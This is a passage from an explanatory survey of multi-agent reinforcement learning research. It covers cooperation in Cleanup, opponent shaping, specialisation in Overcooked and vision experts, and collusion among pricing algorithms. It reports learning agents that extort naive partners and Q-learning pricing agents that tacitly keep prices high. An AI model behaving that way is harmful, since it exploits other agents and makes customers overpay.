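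Of the social motives tested in Cleanup, this one comes closest to building cooperation in by hand, because the reward itself identifies cleaning as the desired behaviour. The paper acknowledges this as a limitation. The reward did not specify how to share the work, though, and both agents and people took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories. The paper suggests that turn-taking is easier to discover because apples soon become scarcer when a cleaner leaves the river, which is a reliable cue for someone else to go. Agents that wander at random are unlikely ever to keep to separate territories by chance.

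Designers who let agents punish one another can even avoid defining good behaviour. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a component that learned from a public record of all punishments to predict which behaviour the group would punish. An agent earned a bonus for punishing behaviour that the group tended to punish and lost twice that amount for punishing anything else. Chance patterns in early punishment therefore developed into norms.

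One test game has red, green and blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so all the agents do better if they agree on one colour. Half of them get double reward from red and half from green, so they disagree about which colour to choose. Agents with the added motive moved closer to a single colour than plain learners did and earned more in total. The gain came from a change in whom they punished, not from punishing less.

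Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. The designers had built in a motivation to punish as others do, which helped agents coordinate but did not ensure that they coordinated on something good. The norms were also fragile in a version of Cleanup with two kinds of waste, where the group's total reward rose sharply and then fell unless the researchers froze the prediction component partway through training. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than plain learners but worse than those with the public record.

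### Opponent shaping put to the test

LOLA shapes its opponent using an explicit model of it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results in AI research, also describes a later method, M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), that doesn't use one.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, tested learning-aware agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent received a reward of 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 2 and its partner −1. Agents trained with an improved version of LOLA cooperated when each looked only a few of its opponent's learning steps ahead. When they looked many steps ahead, rewards were low because each agent was trying to extort the other. One of the resulting policies, when paired with a new naive learner, extorted it into unfair cooperation,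 which showed that the agents had not simply returned to constant defection.

In earlier work, M-FOS had produced cooperation when policies were small tables of probabilities and payoffs were calculated exactly. Meulemans and colleagues applied its learning rule to neural networks that learned from sampled games, and the whole group ended up defecting. By their account, a naive learner typically plays a batch of games before it updates its policy, so a single action by its partner has only a small effect on the update, but the update affects every game in the next batch. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game and loses the effect on later games. Their method, COALA-PG, corrects this weighting without access to the opponent's policy or learning rule.

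Agents trained this way extorted naive learners, but cooperated with one another if their training group included both naive learners and agents of their own kind. When the experimenters removed the naive learners, the agents defected against one another, because without naive partners to extort they had no reason to abandon constant defection.

The method also worked in a two-player version of Cleanup in which agents could temporarily freeze each other. Two COALA-PG agents froze each other less often, shared the cleaning more evenly and earned more than pairs trained by the earlier model-free methods. A COALA-PG agent paired with a naive agent got it to do more of the cleaning, but the naive agent still earned more than it did with agents trained by the other methods. The experimenters did not add a social motive, but they did choose the mixture of partners that cooperation depended on.

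*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that works with more than two agents and with only a partial view of the environment. It adds a term that multiplies how much better than expected an agent has recently done by how much its current action benefits another agent. Agents therefore become more likely to help others after doing well and less likely to after doing badly, which resembles reciprocity.

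### Cooperation from varied partners

Weis and colleagues asked whether cooperation could arise without a separate class of naive learners or a special rule for shaping them. Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs for 100 rounds at a time. In theory, a known last round should undermine cooperation, but the researchers considered 100 rounds long enough for such small networks to behave as if the game had no end.

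A learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. That strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out from the partner's moves.

The experimenters tried A2C, a standard method in which each agent independently learns to increase its own reward, and a new method. In the new method, a network learns to predict the course of a game and simulates 15 rounds ahead before each move. Over ten runs per condition, both methods led to cooperation between the learning agents. When the experimenters removed the fixed strategies, or told each agent whom it was facing, the agents ended in mutual defection.

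To find out why, Weis and colleagues built up the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify a new partner's strategy during a game and to switch to the best reply. This adaptation came from its memory of the game so far, with no change to its weights.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, using its moves to lead the frozen agent into cooperating on unfair terms. With A2C it earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 that steady mutual cooperation would have paid. With the predictive method it earned about 0.9.
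3. They then trained two extorting agents against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation within a game, and the changes to their weights reinforced this from one game to the next.

When agents have mixed partners from the start, all of this happens together. Varied partners also made cooperation possible in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, but there the agents differed in how fast they learned.

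The claim that no special machinery is needed holds best for A2C, although A2C was also the less stable method. In the third stage, some of its runs moved towards cooperation and then slipped back into defection. The evidence from removing the fixed strategies is also clearer for A2C, because for the predictive agents the experimenters changed the preliminary training games at the same time. Nobody rewarded cooperation or specified reciprocity, but the experimenters did decide that half of all games would be against random strategies. Agents that train only with one another would not get that variety unless something else supplied it.

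### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a set of test games from the AI company DeepMind, checks whether agents still cooperate when their partners change. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the first version, which had about 85 test scenarios, and the suite later grew to more than 250. Agents train in a game such as Cleanup. The testers then place them in the same game with partners they have never met, and score only the agents under test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that without this design, researchers may mistake agents' growing dependence on one another's behaviour for progress. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues report that most learning methods produced no cooperation in Cleanup in the original tests.

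A public contest later drew entries from 23 teams, and its organisers tested the finalists on 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, labelled each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it demanded, then used a statistical model to infer each entry's abilities from the scenarios where it scored well. The top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that required no cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The winning entry combined learning with rules that its makers had written by hand for particular games. A high average score in Melting Pot is therefore weak evidence that an agent can cooperate with strangers.

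Experiments with unfamiliar partners also take a lot of computation. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) used a Melting Pot mining game. An agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1, while two agents each get 8 if they mine the same piece of gold within three steps. Each of the method's several training stages took hundreds of millions of steps. The full 27-by-27 map needed more memory than the researchers' graphics processor had, so they trained on a 16-by-16 map and used the full one only for testing.

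### Full control in small worlds

Experimenters in this field decide every rule and reward, and can restart the same group from scratch with one thing changed. This let them establish cause and effect, for example that a late guilt signal does not work and that telling an agent whom it is facing destroys cooperation.

In these experiments, however, the causes operate in very simple worlds and after an enormous amount of practice. The 40 million steps in Gathering amount to 40,000 full episodes. Weis and colleagues' predictive agents drew on about 800,000 games, or 80 million rounds, with two possible moves in each round. *RPM* (2022), which tested a method for cooperating with new partners in Melting Pot, trained its agents for 200 million frames. People learned to cooperate in Cleanup during a one-hour experiment, but they brought a lifetime of experience, whereas these agents started with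 none. The amount of practice these agents needed is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent would need if it began with knowledge of human behaviour.

The games, such as the one in which five agents keep a river clean, also include no one whom cooperation might harm, as it harms customers when independent learners in a simulated market learn to keep prices high.

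## Reinforcement-learning experiments on specialisation

Agents can divide a task without specialising, for instance by each doing the same job in a different place. In two well-known experiments with team games, agents cooperated a lot but showed little sign of lasting roles.

### Hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, ramps and movable boxes. Each hider received a reward of 1 while the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents received no reward for using objects, but after about 25 million episodes the hiders were building shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps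 out of reach. Two more rounds of adaptation followed, and Baker and colleagues counted six stages of strategy in total.

In hide-and-seek, hiders often each brought a box to the building site. When they learned to lock the boxes in place as a defence, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The hiders shared the work but all did the same job. The training set-up also did much to support cooperation, because teammates had a common reward, all the agents used one policy network, and a critic saw the whole environment during training. Agents with separate networks went through the same six stages of strategy but needed more training.

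*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes 30 agents trained to play Capture the Flag in a video game. Teammates could not exchange messages, and each agent learned separately. Agents came to defend their own base, wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear and, for part of training, follow a teammate carrying the flag. These are tactics for particular moments in a game rather than lasting roles. Here too, the designers did much to shape the learning. They matched agents with others of similar skill, replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones, and adjusted each agent's internal rewards to make its team win more often.

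### Cleaners and eaters

Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, found a much clearer split. They trained small language models to play Cleanup, in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river. Before training, the models scored nothing. One model fired its cleaning beam on 95.8% of its turns, even with no dirt in view, and never turned to face the dirt. The researchers therefore replaced single moves with a menu of short tasks, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a particular patch of dirt. Ordinary code carried out the task the model chose and removed impossible tasks from the menu.

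All seven agents used the same language model with fixed weights, but each had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training changed. The agents played several episodes in each round of training. If the team ate more apples in one episode than in the others, every agent became more likely to repeat the choices it had made in that episode. Teams built on one of the models averaged about 93 apples per episode over five training runs. Mao and Perrault examined the roles in one run, where three agents ate apples, three cleaned and ate none, and one hardly moved.

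Nobody had told any agent to clean, but training used the team's total reward, so a cleaner gained as much as an eater from every apple. The agents therefore faced a coordination problem instead of a social dilemma. The researchers checked the roles in only one run, so it is unknown whether different agents would become the cleaners after a restart, as the threshold model predicts for roles that arise by chance.

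Mao and Perrault tested what the private adapters contributed by training a team in which all seven agents shared one adapter. This team averaged 0.10 apples, against 93.25 for the team with private adapters. Its total occasionally jumped to about 55 and then fell back, because the agents tended to all clean or all eat. In a version of Harvest, where every agent can do the same job, the shared adapter did almost as well as private ones (90 apples against 96).

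Private adapters alone did not produce stable roles. In another version, each agent kept its adapter but wrote its commands freely instead of choosing from the menu. All seven agents then ate apples, and the most successful eater changed from one episode to the next. The team scored less, averaging 60, but it also wasted turns on impossible commands, so the lack of stable roles cannot explain the whole loss. Each of these comparisons rests on a single training run.

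### Why shared weights suppress roles

The coordination problem with two programmers shows why agents with shared weights struggle to take different roles. Suppose A writes code with probability p and B with probability q, and otherwise each tests. They succeed if they choose different jobs, so their expected payoff is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

If A and B use one network and observe the same things, p and q must be equal. The payoff is then 2p − 2p², which has a maximum of 0.5 at p = 0.5. Training therefore moves both agents towards choosing between the two actions with equal probability.

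With separate weights, A's gradient is 1 − 2q and B's is 1 − 2p. If p happens to be 0.55 and q 0.45, A's gradient is +0.1 and B's is −0.1. A therefore writes more and B writes less, which widens the gap and makes the next gradients larger. Eventually A always writes, B always tests, and the payoff is 1. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) describes a similar process among competing learners that start out identical and face four kinds of market. One learner won a few early rounds in rising markets, and its weight on those markets grew from 0.25 to 0.82 over 500 rounds.

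Agents that share a network can still act differently if they observe different things, as the hiders did from their different positions. An identifying label can also help, but it was apparently not enough in Cleanup, since the prompts shown in Mao and Perrault's paper already number the agents. Mao and Perrault attribute the failure to averaging, in which the updates from a cleaner's experience and an eater's experience change the same weights and cancel out.

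*Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) casts some doubt on that explanation. It examines a single policy that has to behave differently in successive phases of a task. Performance fell as the number of phases grew. A larger network did not fix this, and conflict between the updates from different phases was not the main cause. The policy shared weights across phases rather than across agents, so the results do not settle what went wrong in Cleanup, but they suggest that adding capacity to a shared network may not bring roles back.

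Several methods are designed to let agents differ while keeping the efficiency of a shared network. Some share only part of the network, or share it only within groups of agents. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes periodically measuring how much the agents differ and regrouping them accordingly.

Another remedy is a diversity bonus, an extra reward for behaving differently from the other agents. One common form uses a second network that predicts from an agent's behaviour which agent it is. The bonus is ln(p/q), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct agent and q is the probability of picking that agent at random. With two indistinguishable agents, the bonus is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. If the network assigns a probability of 90% to the correct agent, the bonus is ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59. This rewards each agent for developing recognisable habits,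 even when those habits don't increase its task reward.

The habits need not be useful, since an agent could earn this bonus by always walking along the left-hand wall. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* points out that work on such methods assumes tasks in which differences help. Because the bonus rewards differences, the differences among agents trained with it are not emergent.

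### Testing cooks alone

A team's score may not show how its members work together. Mao and Perrault also trained pairs of agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. Every delivery rewards both cooks. In one kitchen a barrier separates the cooks, but each half contains everything needed to make soup. The trained cooks never passed anything to each other there, and one of them chose to wait on 72% of its decisions. Their average of 6.8 soups delivered per episode could still be mistaken for a sign of good teamwork.

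The researchers then ran each trained cook alone in the same kitchen and compared the solo scores with the pair's score to distinguish cooperation from parallel work. If one cook alone matches the pair, its partner contributes nothing. If the two solo scores add up to roughly the pair's score, the cooks are working in parallel. If the pair scores far more than that sum, the cooks depend on each other.

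One cook delivered 4 soups alone and the other delivered 2. Mao and Perrault describe the pair as one worker and one idler, but a cook that had been doing all the work should have delivered nearly 7 soups alone. The two solo scores add up to 6, which better fits the cooks working in parallel. Either way, each cook had learned to do the whole job without the other.

In a second kitchen, one side had the ingredients and the other had the pots and the serving window. Cooks trained there delivered 7.57 soups together and none alone. The layout made it impossible to deliver soup alone, so the pair's score is the stronger evidence of coordination. Every soup required one cook to pass onions over the counter and the other to use them. The layout also determined who did which job, so the agents learned to coordinate but did not work out their roles for themselves.

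Solo tests are harder to interpret when the layout does not show whether an agent relied on its partner, because an agent that has never been alone may fail simply because the situation is unfamiliar.

Scores can also understate cooperation. In Harvest, training raised the number of apples only from about 77 to 98. But the untrained agents had stripped all six patches by about step 200, while the trained team still had two or three alive at step 400. Roughly two of the trained agents picked apples while the others waited.

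### Which kitchens produce specialists

Mieczkowski and colleagues used Overcooked to test their prediction that agents specialise when a task leaves little room for two generalists to work at once. In each of 3,200 kitchens, they trained five pairs of agents with a shared reward and analysed the best-scoring pair. They measured specialisation by comparing how often each agent performed actions such as fetching onions or serving soup. The measure is 0 if both agents performed the actions in the same proportions and 1 if they had no actions in common.

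About three-quarters of the pairs scored 0.5 or more, and nearly half scored above 0.9. As predicted, pairs specialised less when the model allowed more parallel work, though the correlation was moderate (−0.49). Adding a second pot lowered average specialisation from 0.77 to 0.57, while adding bowls or serving stations made no clear difference. This fits the theory if pots are the bottleneck, since each soup occupies a pot while it cooks.

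Predicted parallelizability correctly classified 74% of the kitchens as producing high or low specialisation. It was right 93% of the time when it predicted specialists but only 46% of the time when it predicted generalists, because many agents in those kitchens specialised too.

Large kitchens were part of the reason. In a second experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues made every kitchen five squares by five and varied the dividers and the number of pots. The correlation strengthened to −0.67 and accuracy on held-out cases rose to 91%. Specialisation averaged 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two. Designers can therefore encourage or discourage roles by changing the workplace, without adding a diversity bonus.

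A third experiment added empty space to a kitchen without changing the best way to cook in it. For soup with three onions, the best strategy was for both agents to be generalists. When agents could walk into the extra space, average specialisation rose from 0.31 in the smallest kitchen to 0.75 in the largest, and average reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that agents settle for one narrow job when exploration is difficult because it is easier to learn than the whole task. When agents could not enter the extra space, their reward still fell, but specialisation showed no clear trend. The evidence for excessive specialisation is therefore strongest where agents had more space to explore. These results also mean that finding specialists in a trained team is not, by itself, evidence that specialisation is the best strategy for the task.

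### Removing the central router

If specialisation helps, a group of specialists should beat both a single generalist and an equally large group without specialists. Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts*. They began with four identical neural networks and an unlabelled mixture of six kinds of image, including faces, flowers, aerial views and driving scenes. Each network saw 30% of an image and had to predict a description of the hidden parts. The four networks learned this by correcting their prediction errors. Reinforcement learning was used to train the routers, small networks that chose which of the four should handle an image.

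Davtyan and colleagues removed central control in steps:

1. A fixed rule divided the training images among the networks, either at random or by grouping similar images using information that the networks did not have.
2. One central router learned to assign images, with a higher reward when the chosen network made a smaller error.
3. Each network had its own router and passed images to others. Its router's reward still depended on the other network's error.
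4. In the final arrangement, called DISCO, a network could do the task itself with help. It received some of the helper's internal calculations, and its router's reward was the reduction in its own error. Training never adjusted the helper to make its messages more useful.

The table gives the share of hidden patches for which the correct patch was among the five closest matches to the prediction. Specialisation runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the best network for an image depends on the kind of image.

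| Arrangement | Specialisation | Chosen network does the task | Random network does it with the chosen network's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist | – | 0.653 | – |
| Random split | 0.01 | 0.642 | 0.643 |
| Split by similarity | 0.96 | 0.678 | 0.618 |
| Central router | 0.79 | 0.678 | 0.620 |
| Separate routers, handing over | 0.93 | 0.665 | 0.626 |
| DISCO | 0.93 | 0.662 | 0.653 |

The random split did worse than one generalist, although it used four networks and the same total amount of training, so having more networks does not explain why the specialised groups did better. Their advantage was small, and removing the central router reduced it. A specialist was also poor at images outside its speciality. DISCO made up for this, and a randomly chosen network did as well as the generalist when it had help. When the researchers trained networks to use messages but assigned images at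 random, the messages brought almost no benefit, because no network had learned anything that the others had not.

For 98.3% of images, the routers of all the other networks favoured the network that performed best on that image. The routers had learned this only from how much each helper reduced their own network's error. With eight networks, agreement fell to 88%. Specialisation also appeared in three further DISCO runs with a quarter of the training.

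All the learned routers were still subject to one central influence, a penalty for using the networks unevenly. Without it, DISCO's routers soon relied on a single network, which was best on 90% of images and performed no better than the generalist. The designers therefore pushed the routers to spread the work out, but the match between networks and kinds of image emerged from training.

### Roles under a central critic

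*LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) also reports roles that no prompt specified, but its agents had much more central help. Each agent is a language model whose policy is a written set of instructions. After an episode, a central critic, also a language model, reviews everything the agents did and writes a separate assessment of each one's contribution. Other language models use these assessments to suggest changes and rewrite each agent's instructions. The agents then act without the critic.

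In a coding task, two agents began as identical problem-solvers. After five rounds of revision, one concentrated on writing the program and the other on reviewing and improving it. Yao and colleagues call this specialisation emergent because the initial prompts did not mention the roles. But a critic that sees the whole team and gives each member different advice can divide the work much as a manager would. DISCO's routers, by contrast, had to learn from their own network's errors whom to ask.

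The benefit of the coding roles is also uncertain, because Yao and colleagues present them as an example and do not measure them. Their method solved 73.2% of problems on a standard coding test, against 70.1% for the best alternative. Performance in Overcooked fell when they replaced the individual assessments with feedback on the whole team. Individual feedback evidently helped, but it can improve each agent's work whether or not the agents specialise. To isolate the value of the roles, an experimenter would have to keep the critic but prevent the agents from dividing the work.

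## Pricing algorithms in simulated and real markets

Economists have looked for collusion among pricing algorithms in simulated markets, where they can inspect the algorithms and interfere with them, and in data from petrol stations and online shops, where they usually see only the prices. None of the algorithms in this section is a language model.

### Bertrand competition and the cartel threshold

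In Bertrand competition, firms choose prices and customers then decide where to buy. Suppose two firms sell identical goods that cost 1 to make, and everyone buys from the cheaper firm. If one charges 2, the other can charge 1.99 and take the whole market. The first then gains by charging 1.98, and the undercutting continues until the price is 1 and neither firm makes a profit.

If the firms meet again and again, the threat of a price war can stop the undercutting. Let n equal firms share the monopoly profit M, the most they can earn in total per period. A firm that keeps its price high gets M/n in every period, so R = M/n. A firm that undercuts slightly gets almost all of M once (T = M) and nothing after that (P = 0), because the others respond by pricing at cost. The grim-trigger threshold, d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), then becomes

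d ≥ (M − M/n) / M = 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. A cartel is harder to sustain with more members because each member's share shrinks while the gain from undercutting stays the same.

The threshold is lower when products differ, since an undercutter wins only some of its rival's customers and firms still make some profit in a price war. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates such a market. In its main experiment, each of two firms earns about 0.223 per period if they compete and 0.337 if they price as a monopolist would. A firm that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price can earn about 0.412 for one period. The grim trigger threshold is therefore (0.412 − 0.337) / (0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.4.

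### The collusion index

Researchers measure how far a group has moved from competition towards monopoly with a collusion index:

(average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

Nash profit is what each firm earns in the equilibrium of a single round. The index is 0 for firms that compete fully and 1 for a perfect cartel. If the two firms above each earn an average profit of 0.32, the index is (0.32 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) ≈ 0.85.

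Small positive values mean little, because the simulated firms choose from a fixed list of prices that does not include the exact Nash price. If both firms settle on the nearest listed price above it, they score about 0.12.

### How Q-learners came to charge high prices

Calvano and colleagues gave each firm its own Q-learning agent, which knew nothing about the market and could not send messages. In each period, an agent goes through three steps:

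1. It looks up the current state, which here is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. The agent's table has an entry for every price in every state, 3,375 in all, and each entry estimates the long-run profit from charging that price in that state.
2. It chooses a price. Usually this is the price with the highest entry, but with some probability the agent explores by picking a price at random. This probability starts at 1 and shrinks steadily. In the main experiment it was about 2% after a million periods.
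3. It observes its profit and the new state, and updates the one entry it has just used:

   new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + d × highest entry in the new state).

The learning rate α is the weight given to new experience. In the main experiment α was 0.15 and d was 0.95. If the old entry is 6, the profit 0.3 and the highest entry in the new state 6.4, the new entry is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6.4) ≈ 6.06. The term 0.95 × 6.4 lets the agent learn that a price cut that raises its profit now can lead to a state in which it earns less.

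The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped each one when neither agent's best choices had changed for 100,000 periods. The average collusion index was between 0.7 and 0.9 over a wide range of learning and exploration rates, and 0.85 in the main experiment.

Two results match the theory of repeated play, which predicts that cooperation will fail when agents care little about the future or cannot see past moves. First, the index fell as d fell, reaching 0.16 at d = 0.35. It began to fall well before d reached the threshold of 0.4, however, so the agents did not follow the formula exactly. Second, agents with no memory of past prices scored only slightly more than the list of prices alone would produce.

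The index was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. One likely reason for the decline is that learning became harder. The table grows to about 50,000 entries with three firms and more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stayed the same. When the researchers let three agents explore more, the index rose to about 0.75. The cartel threshold does not explain the decline, because a d of 0.95 is far above what three or four firms need to sustain a cartel, even when their goods are identical. Collusion weakened most when one firm entered and left the market at random, but the index stayed well above the competitive level.

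### The forced price cut

High prices could mean that each agent deters the other from undercutting, or merely that neither has learned that undercutting is profitable. To find out which, Calvano and colleagues waited until the agents' strategies had stabilised, then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. Afterwards, both agents followed their learned strategies again.

After one agent was forced to cut its price, both it and its rival cut their prices in the next period. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut. Both then raised their prices gradually and were usually back at the original level after five to seven periods. In over 95% of cases, the deviating agent lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut.

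The researchers concluded that the agents had learned to punish and forgive. They thought this made sense for learners that explore, because under grim trigger the first random price cut would have ended cooperation for a long time. They also noted that after a small forced cut, both agents cut their prices further before raising them, which would not be expected of a system simply drifting back to its resting point.

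### Firms that take turns

Competing algorithms rarely change their prices at the same moment. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, therefore had two Q-learners take turns, with each price staying in force until that firm's next turn. The firms sold identical goods, and each agent could respond only to its rival's current price, not to earlier ones.

When the agents had only a few prices to choose from, they often settled on a collusive equilibrium and responded to undercutting with a price war. With more prices, they increasingly fell into cycles in which they undercut each other step by step until one of them jumped back to a high price. Petrol prices in many cities follow the same pattern. The agents' cycles were generally not equilibria, since at least one agent could have done better, but they kept average prices above the competitive level.

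Taking turns also changes the competitive benchmark. In Klein's market, each firm earns 0.125 per period under full collusion and would earn zero by pricing at cost. With alternating moves, however, even the most competitive equilibrium that Klein considers is a price cycle, which yields about 0.061 with a short list of prices. A profit of 0.1 would therefore give an index of about 0.61, compared with 0.8 if the benchmark were zero profit.

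### Collusion by mistake

Algorithms can also arrive at high prices because they explore badly. If two firms happen to raise their prices at the same time, each loses few customers because the other has become more expensive too. An algorithm that doesn't take its rival's price into account will estimate that raising prices loses few customers, and it may never test cutting its price alone. Calvano and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this "collusion by mistake". They also cite an older simulation of firms choosing how much to produce. In it, agents with no memory and no concern for the future, which could not have been threatening each other, restricted output even more than far-sighted agents did.

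More exploration can prevent such mistakes. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, cites simulations in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. Both explanations of high prices are possible in theory. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learners keep prices high without punishment, and others under which they play a form of grim trigger.

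At a middle setting, Calvano and colleagues' agents needed an average of 850,000 periods of training to settle. If firms changed prices every five minutes, that would take about eight years. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learners find collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm, and only if its competitors commit to the same algorithm.

Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise long before the agents settle, and that firms can train their algorithms in simulation first. However, their own test shows that such training has limits. When they paired agents from different sessions, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

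The long training times in simulations of algorithmic collusion seem to be partly a feature of Q-learning, which updates a single table entry at a time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a more modern method that can choose any price instead of picking from a list. This method could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six months if prices are set every five minutes. In 36% of simulations, punishment made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the others, a cut was usually profitable, but the gain was typically only a few hundredths of a percent.

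**Exploitable strategies.** Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of Q-learners, then switched learning off and examined their strategies. They calculated their index from prices instead of profits and got 0.67. This is closer to the original result than it looks, because profit rises more slowly as the price approaches the monopoly level. If both firms charged the average price in these sessions, their profits would give an index of about 0.86.

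The forced price cut also produced the same price war and recovery, and it was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But three further tests cast doubt on the idea that the agents had learned to punish undercutting:

- When the researchers forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut.
- In 89% of pairs, the two strategies led back to the same prices or price cycle from every one of the 225 states. The pair would therefore have recovered from any disturbance, whatever caused it. Pairs with random tables also returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, although they took about 14 periods instead of 5.
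- The researchers calculated the best possible plan against each agent's fixed strategy, allowing for repeated price cuts. It raised profits by an average of 17.5%.

Calvano and colleagues had also noticed that nearly all starting points led back to the same prices, but they took this as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation. The observation fits both readings. The reaction to price rises is not decisive either, because a strategy that enforces an agreed price could punish any departure from it, including a rise, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept.

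The 17.5% gain is harder to explain, because Calvano and colleagues had found that their agents were within about 0.2% of the best response on average, and concluded that even a clever opponent could hardly exploit them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the 0.2% figure covers only a single price change, after which the agent returns to its usual strategy. Training accounted for part of the gap, since the gain from the best plan was 10.4% in five pairs that they trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original experiment. The agents' strategies therefore deter a single price cut but not a longer-term plan to exploit them, and prices stayed high partly because neither agent ever tried such a plan.

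How long such prices would last depends partly on which explanation is right. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon abandon an algorithm that fell far short of maximising profit. A rival with better software could exploit the agents in the replication, which might end the high prices. Under either explanation, customers pay too much in the meantime.

### Two routes to collusion in simulated trading

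In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a financial market and found that punishment and poor learning can each produce collusion, under different conditions. Two Q-learners play speculators who know what an asset is worth. They profit by buying when it is cheap, but their orders push the price up towards the asset's true value. They therefore earn more if both trade cautiously, but each can gain by buying more while the other holds back. Other traders place random orders, called noise, and a market maker sets the price from the total of all orders. The speculators see past prices but not each other's orders.

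When there was little noise and many investors traded without regard to information about the asset's value, the speculators learned a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously until the price moved far from its usual level, then traded aggressively for a time, which reduced everyone's profits. This strategy can deter cheating only if each speculator can infer from the price what the other did, so it fails when there is too much noise.

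In noisy markets the speculators still earned more than competition would allow, but they did not punish each other. Dou and colleagues trace this to a bias in how the agents learn. Suppose a cautious order always earns 0.6, while an aggressive one earns 3 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 1. The agent's estimate for aggressive orders starts at 1, and each new result counts for half. If the first aggressive order loses, the estimate falls to 0, so the agent switches to cautious orders and, unless it explores, never learns that aggressive ones earn more on average. If the first order wins, the estimate rises to 2 and the agent places another aggressive order, but if that one loses, the estimate falls to 0.5 and the agent switches then. The researchers call this outcome "artificial stupidity".

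The same changes affect the two routes to collusion differently. Less noise increased collusion through price triggers but reduced collusion through biased learning. A higher discount factor also increased collusion through price triggers, but made little difference with biased learning. A higher learning rate increased the bias because each unlucky result counted for more. An investigator who could vary these conditions could tell which route a group of algorithms had taken, even if the profits looked the same.

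Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling behaviour "collusion" when it involves no agreement or intent. The objection is weak for price triggers, because tacit collusion needs no agreement. It is stronger for biased learning, where neither speculator restrains the other by reacting to its behaviour, although other traders still lose money.

The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, and all the speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms could break up the collusion that comes from biased learning. They suggest that no speculator would want to adopt one, since the others would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. But rejecting a better algorithm for this reason would require foresight about the whole market, which the simulated agents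 did not have.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority in real time, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened to stations' margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price.

The records do not show which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in four aspects of each station's pricing: how often it changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to the oil price and to local weather. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, describe the method in a summary with the same title. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these aspects changed most sharply within the same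 four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

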